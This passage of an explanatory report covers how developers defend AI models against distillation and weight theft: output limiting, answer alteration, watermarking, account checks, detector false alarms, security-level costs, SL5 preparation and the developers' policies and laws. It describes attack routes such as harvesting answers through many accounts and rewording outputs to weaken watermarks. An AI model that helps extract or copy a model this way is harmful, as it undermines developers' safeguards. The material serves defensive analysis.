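Developers can also send less information with each answer. Limiting or removing token probabilities in response to the extraction attack did little harm to customers, because few need them. Hiding the model's reasoning does more harm, since customers use it to check answers. Cutting steps from the answer itself would affect legitimate customers and distillers alike. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a mathematician and a distiller may ask for the same proof, and missing steps make it less useful to both.

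Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by about 90–99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the company counted reasoning tokens. The count can't include distillers whom Anthropic has failed to recognise. A competitor may also need less of the full reasoning than the figure implies if summaries work nearly as well after further training. Javaheri and colleagues published before Anthropic's announcement, so a fair test would repeat their experiment against the new defences.

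The evidence for secretly altering answers, as the US agencies recommend, is weaker. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three initially made the student worse, but after reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions had almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered answers. The strongest version did lasting damage, but only because the teacher had become very bad. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. However, the student had only half a billion parameters, and other methods may do better.

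A developer can watermark a model's answers by making certain words slightly more likely, a statistical pattern that customers don't notice but the developer can measure. Another model trained on enough of these answers may pick up the same pattern, which gives the developer evidence of copying. This evidence comes only after the copying has happened, and the copier may be able to weaken the watermark by having a different model reword the answers.

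### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks make it more expensive to open 1,000 accounts. They also exclude people without the right documents and leave the developer with copies of passports that could be stolen. A check at sign-up doesn't show who uses the account later, since a genuine customer can resell access.

Tiered access lets a developer keep checks light for most people. Anyone can use the ordinary service at low volume, but customers who want higher limits, more detailed outputs or help with sensitive subjects must prove who they are and why they need the extra access. The checks for sensitive subjects help address harmful use by paying customers. Rate limits do little to prevent such use because a single conversation may be enough, as GAO's covert tests suggested. With a verified tier, a developer can refuse more of the dangerous requests from unverified users without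 blocking professionals such as the Hugging Face staff who needed a model to analyse an attack.

Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it strengthened the checks on all three. Developers should keep monitoring verified accounts, since a customer may lie in the application or lose a key later.

### Privacy, false alarms and honest researchers

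To link accounts run by the same person, a developer has to compare what different customers ask. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling everyone's queries for this purpose creates significant privacy risks. The pool might contain medical questions, legal problems and company secrets, and sharing it with other developers would make a leak more damaging. Payment details, network addresses and the timing of requests reveal much less, so a developer can use them to find suspicious groups of accounts, then examine only those groups' prompts. It can also share these kinds of technical data with other companies without sharing the conversations.

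Even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than dishonest ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's new defences. Suppose the developer in the example has 2 million honest accounts, and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them while catching 900 of the competitor's 1,000. It would flag 2,000 honest accounts and 900 dishonest ones, so 69% of the flagged accounts would be honest. It is reasonable to slow these accounts down while a person reviews them, but not to close them all automatically. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic may charge customers for legitimate requests that it blocks.

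Researchers are especially likely to trigger false alarms. They ask models to explain their reasoning on hard problems, use them to grade other models and generate large sets of examples. The Frontier Model Forum lists all three among distillers' methods. A red team that follows the earlier advice to repeat an attack 300 times will also send hundreds of nearly identical prompts. Verified research accounts would reduce the problem if independent researchers and people outside rich universities can get them.

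Secretly altered answers would do researchers the most harm. If a detector wrongly flags a safety tester as a distiller, the tester may publish a wrong conclusion about the model without learning that the answers were altered. A developer that suspects an account should refuse the request openly and offer an appeal reviewed by a person, even though an open refusal also alerts a real distiller, who can then try another account.

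## How much weight security is worth its cost?

Every protection for weights costs money, time or convenience, so a company has to decide how much protection each model deserves. It needs to consider how much harm a theft would do, how long the model will stay ahead of models that anyone can download, and which attackers would want it. It can then make a rough comparison:

expected saving = (chance of theft without the measure − chance with it) × harm

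A security measure is worth buying if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its full cost, including delays and restrictions on staff. Nobody has good estimates of the probabilities involved, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

### Two invented models

A translation firm with 15 employees fine-tunes an open-weight model on contracts it has translated. A rival would gain little from stealing the model, but a criminal might extract clients' confidential terms from it and demand a ransom. A frontier developer has an unreleased model that can do much of the developer's own AI research, and both rival companies and states would want it. The developer expects the model to stay six months ahead of any open model.

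| | Translation firm | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the owner | £100,000 in lost clients and legal bills | $5 billion in lost business |
| Effect of protection on the chance of theft | Falls from 5% to 1% a year | Falls from 20% to 10% over six months |
| Expected saving | £4,000 a year | $500 million |
| Cost of protection | £2,000 a year | $200 million, plus a 10% slowdown in research |

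The firm should take the model off its laptops, encrypt it and require a second login step. It should not then spend £40,000 on confidential computing, because eliminating the remaining 1% risk would save only £1,000 a year. Removing clients' names before training would probably be a better use of its money, since it reduces the harm from any theft.

The developer's decision depends on how much the protection slows research. Over six months, a 10% slowdown means losing 2.6 weeks of research. If each week is worth $100 million, protection costs $460 million in total and is just worthwhile. With a 15% slowdown, it would cost $590 million, and the developer would lose money by buying it.

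Now suppose that a theft would also do $20 billion of harm to other people, for example through cyberattacks. The expected saving rises to $2.5 billion, but most of it goes to people who aren't paying for the protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that companies are likely to underinvest in security for this reason.

### Should developers prepare for SL5 now?

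Thiergart and colleagues want developers to start before they know whether they will need SL5, because parts of it take years. Their draft calls for rooms whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell that blocks sound and radio signals, with no wireless devices and no windows unless safety codes require them. Adding such a shell to a finished data centre could mean rebuilding much of it. New security features for chips also take years.

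IAPS agrees that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. This matters now because companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on AI data centres.

Preparing for SL5 is cheaper than operating at it. A developer can build the rooms and order the hardware while its researchers work as usual, and impose the full restrictions only if a model warrants them. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a model that automates AI research. Much of its value would come from work inside the company, so isolating it would cost less revenue than isolating a public chatbot.

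One objection is that no company can keep out a determined state. IAPS acknowledges that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. A model's weights also have to be readable somewhere while it runs.

Supporters can reply that SL5 doesn't have to be perfect. RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". Even if it failed against a few of those, it could stop many of the more routine state operations, and a theft that succeeds only after the model has lost its lead does less harm. This depends on companies building the inconvenient parts too. A developer that called its network SL5 but kept a few outside connections would bear much of the expense and be falsely confident in its security.

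The second objection is that isolation slows research. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its work on isolated networks from May to September 2026 so that staff could focus on general hardening, which it expected to do more for safety. It has not published how much its prototypes slow work down, a figure that would help settle the argument given the frontier developer's narrow margin.

Thiergart and colleagues would limit the slowdown by letting researchers outside the weight enclaves test code that had not had full human review. Preparing late can also cause delay. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That pause was mainly about containing the model rather than preventing theft.

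The third objection is to government involvement. Thiergart and colleagues think adequate vetting may require classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. A government that vets a company's staff could also influence whom it hires, and might exclude foreign researchers. IAPS recommends government help that carries less of this risk, such as writing a security standard for AI data centres, paying for research and sharing intelligence about threats. But none of these would reveal whether a job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service, so the objection still applies to vetting.

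Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but the SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about AI safety, argues that SL4 would be too weak once AI substantially accelerates research, because a state would make stealing such a system a top priority. If Anthropic and the commenter are both right, the most dangerous period could begin before SL5 is ready.

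The case for preparing for SL5 is stronger than the case for imposing it today. A developer planning a new data centre should include shielded rooms, press chip-makers for the features it needs and test isolated work on a small scale. If these preparations and ordinary hardening need the same engineers, hardening should come first, because it is useful immediately and against every class of attacker.

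### When a similar model is free to download

Secrecy loses most of its value once anyone can download a comparable model. If open models are six months behind the hypothetical frontier model, stealing it on the first day gives the thief a six-month lead, which shrinks to one month if the theft happens five months later. If an egress limit stretched the theft to 200 days, open models would catch up before it was complete.

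A developer that keeps a model closed also gives up the benefits of open release. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control as reasons organisations adopt open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff benefited in this way when they used an open-weight model to analyse the attack on their systems. Open release also lets outside researchers examine the weights directly.

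Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets Google accept weaker security for a model if less protected public models have similar abilities, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. This makes sense for one model, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the security standard for all of them.

Secrecy still helps if the model has a dangerous ability that no open model matches and someone uses the delay to prepare. Suppose the model is unusually good at finding software flaws. In six months, defenders could use it to find and repair many flaws before criminals had an equivalent tool. If they repaired nothing, secrecy would only postpone the attacks. Open and closed models have to be compared on the particular ability, since an open model may match a closed one at writing essays but not at finding flaws.

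A short lead can also have lasting effects. Someone who steals a model that can do AI research could use it to build a better one, and would still have that better model after an open model matched the stolen one. This is the best argument for spending heavily to protect a model that will be obsolete within a year.

### Research ideas and RAND's 2026 study

A developer can protect its weights and still lose the knowledge it used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", the new techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. An eight-month lead in methods is therefore roughly equivalent to twice the computing power.

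Some of these ideas can be explained in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models depend on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

The study lists 44 attack routes, most from RAND's work on model weights. Six are new, including coaxing employees into talking, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The routes that even amateurs could use depend more on the defenders' mistakes than on the attacker's skill. AI tools can also leak ideas, as when a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase reveals one team's secret project to another.

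RAND's five security levels for insights correspond to the same five classes of attacker and add to the protections for weights. The lowest two are mostly standard good practice. The third adds formal data classification, an insider-threat programme, and separated networks. The top two include isolated and shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

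From the second level upwards, the main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that fewer people and machines hold all of it. For example, one team could know how the company selects its training data and another how it schedules training, with neither knowing the full recipe. But researchers who can't talk to each other may duplicate work or miss a useful combination of ideas. RAND expects protecting this knowledge to interfere with work more than protecting weights does, because the restrictions affect conversations and documents as well as a set of files.

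Leaks of ideas weaken the case for spending on weight security but don't remove it, because stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas an idea helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A well-equipped rival might still prefer the idea, since it can improve every model the rival builds afterwards. A developer can therefore choose different security levels for weights and ideas. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

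RAND's study relies on the judgement of 20 experts and doesn't estimate how much damage the theft of a particular idea would do. It can help a developer choose protections for an idea, but not decide whether the idea is worth protecting.

### What leading developers commit to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published safety policies in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describe their aims for weight security in quite different terms.

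Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that stopping alone could leave less careful companies in the lead. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It had narrowed the scope of these protections to exclude sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the month it introduced them.

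Anthropic's policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following its recommendations unilaterally. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this capability threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The recommendation therefore now applies, but the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to follow it.

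Google recommends a security level for each dangerous ability. It recommends SL2+ for models that give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. SL2+ is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google accepts that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but thinks defenders can adapt and that the harm to innovation from higher security would probably outweigh the benefit. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for those that can fully automate its AI researchers' work.

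Google adopts RAND's goals for these levels but not its lists of measures, so it could claim SL3 without doing everything RAND suggests. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes SL2+ but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists controls such as encryption, approval by several people and restricted outgoing connections, but it doesn't name a RAND level. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out.

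| Developer | Stated aim for weights | Checks it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 or better; SL4 as an industry recommendation | Outside review of procedures about once a year; outside review of some risk reports |
| Google | SL2+, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Penetration tests and other assessments |
| OpenAI | A list of controls | Internal and outside tests, SOC 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification |

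None of these documents reports an independent test against a particular class of attacker, so the SL3 and SL4 in these policies are targets rather than tested levels of protection. Anthropic's yearly review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are general information-security standards, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training and do not adequately cover checkpoints, for example. A certificate is therefore good evidence of ordinary security but weak evidence that a state would fail to steal the weights.

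### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing fairly modest protections.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for incident reports.

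SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A state could copy a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft. Anthropic's (2026) legislative proposal would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights. This is a better rule, because the authorities could warn other developers before anyone was hurt. Companies don't always volunteer such information. IAPS notes that OpenAI decided not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it believed the attacker had acted alone.

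Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt measures to match. An early METR template for such frameworks set RAND's SL3 goals as the minimum, but the final code doesn't set a fixed level.

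The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model's weights are already available to download. This is largely in line with the argument that secrecy loses its value when open models catch up. But it could leave a gap, because the exempt model may be weaker overall and still be better than the open one at a dangerous task.
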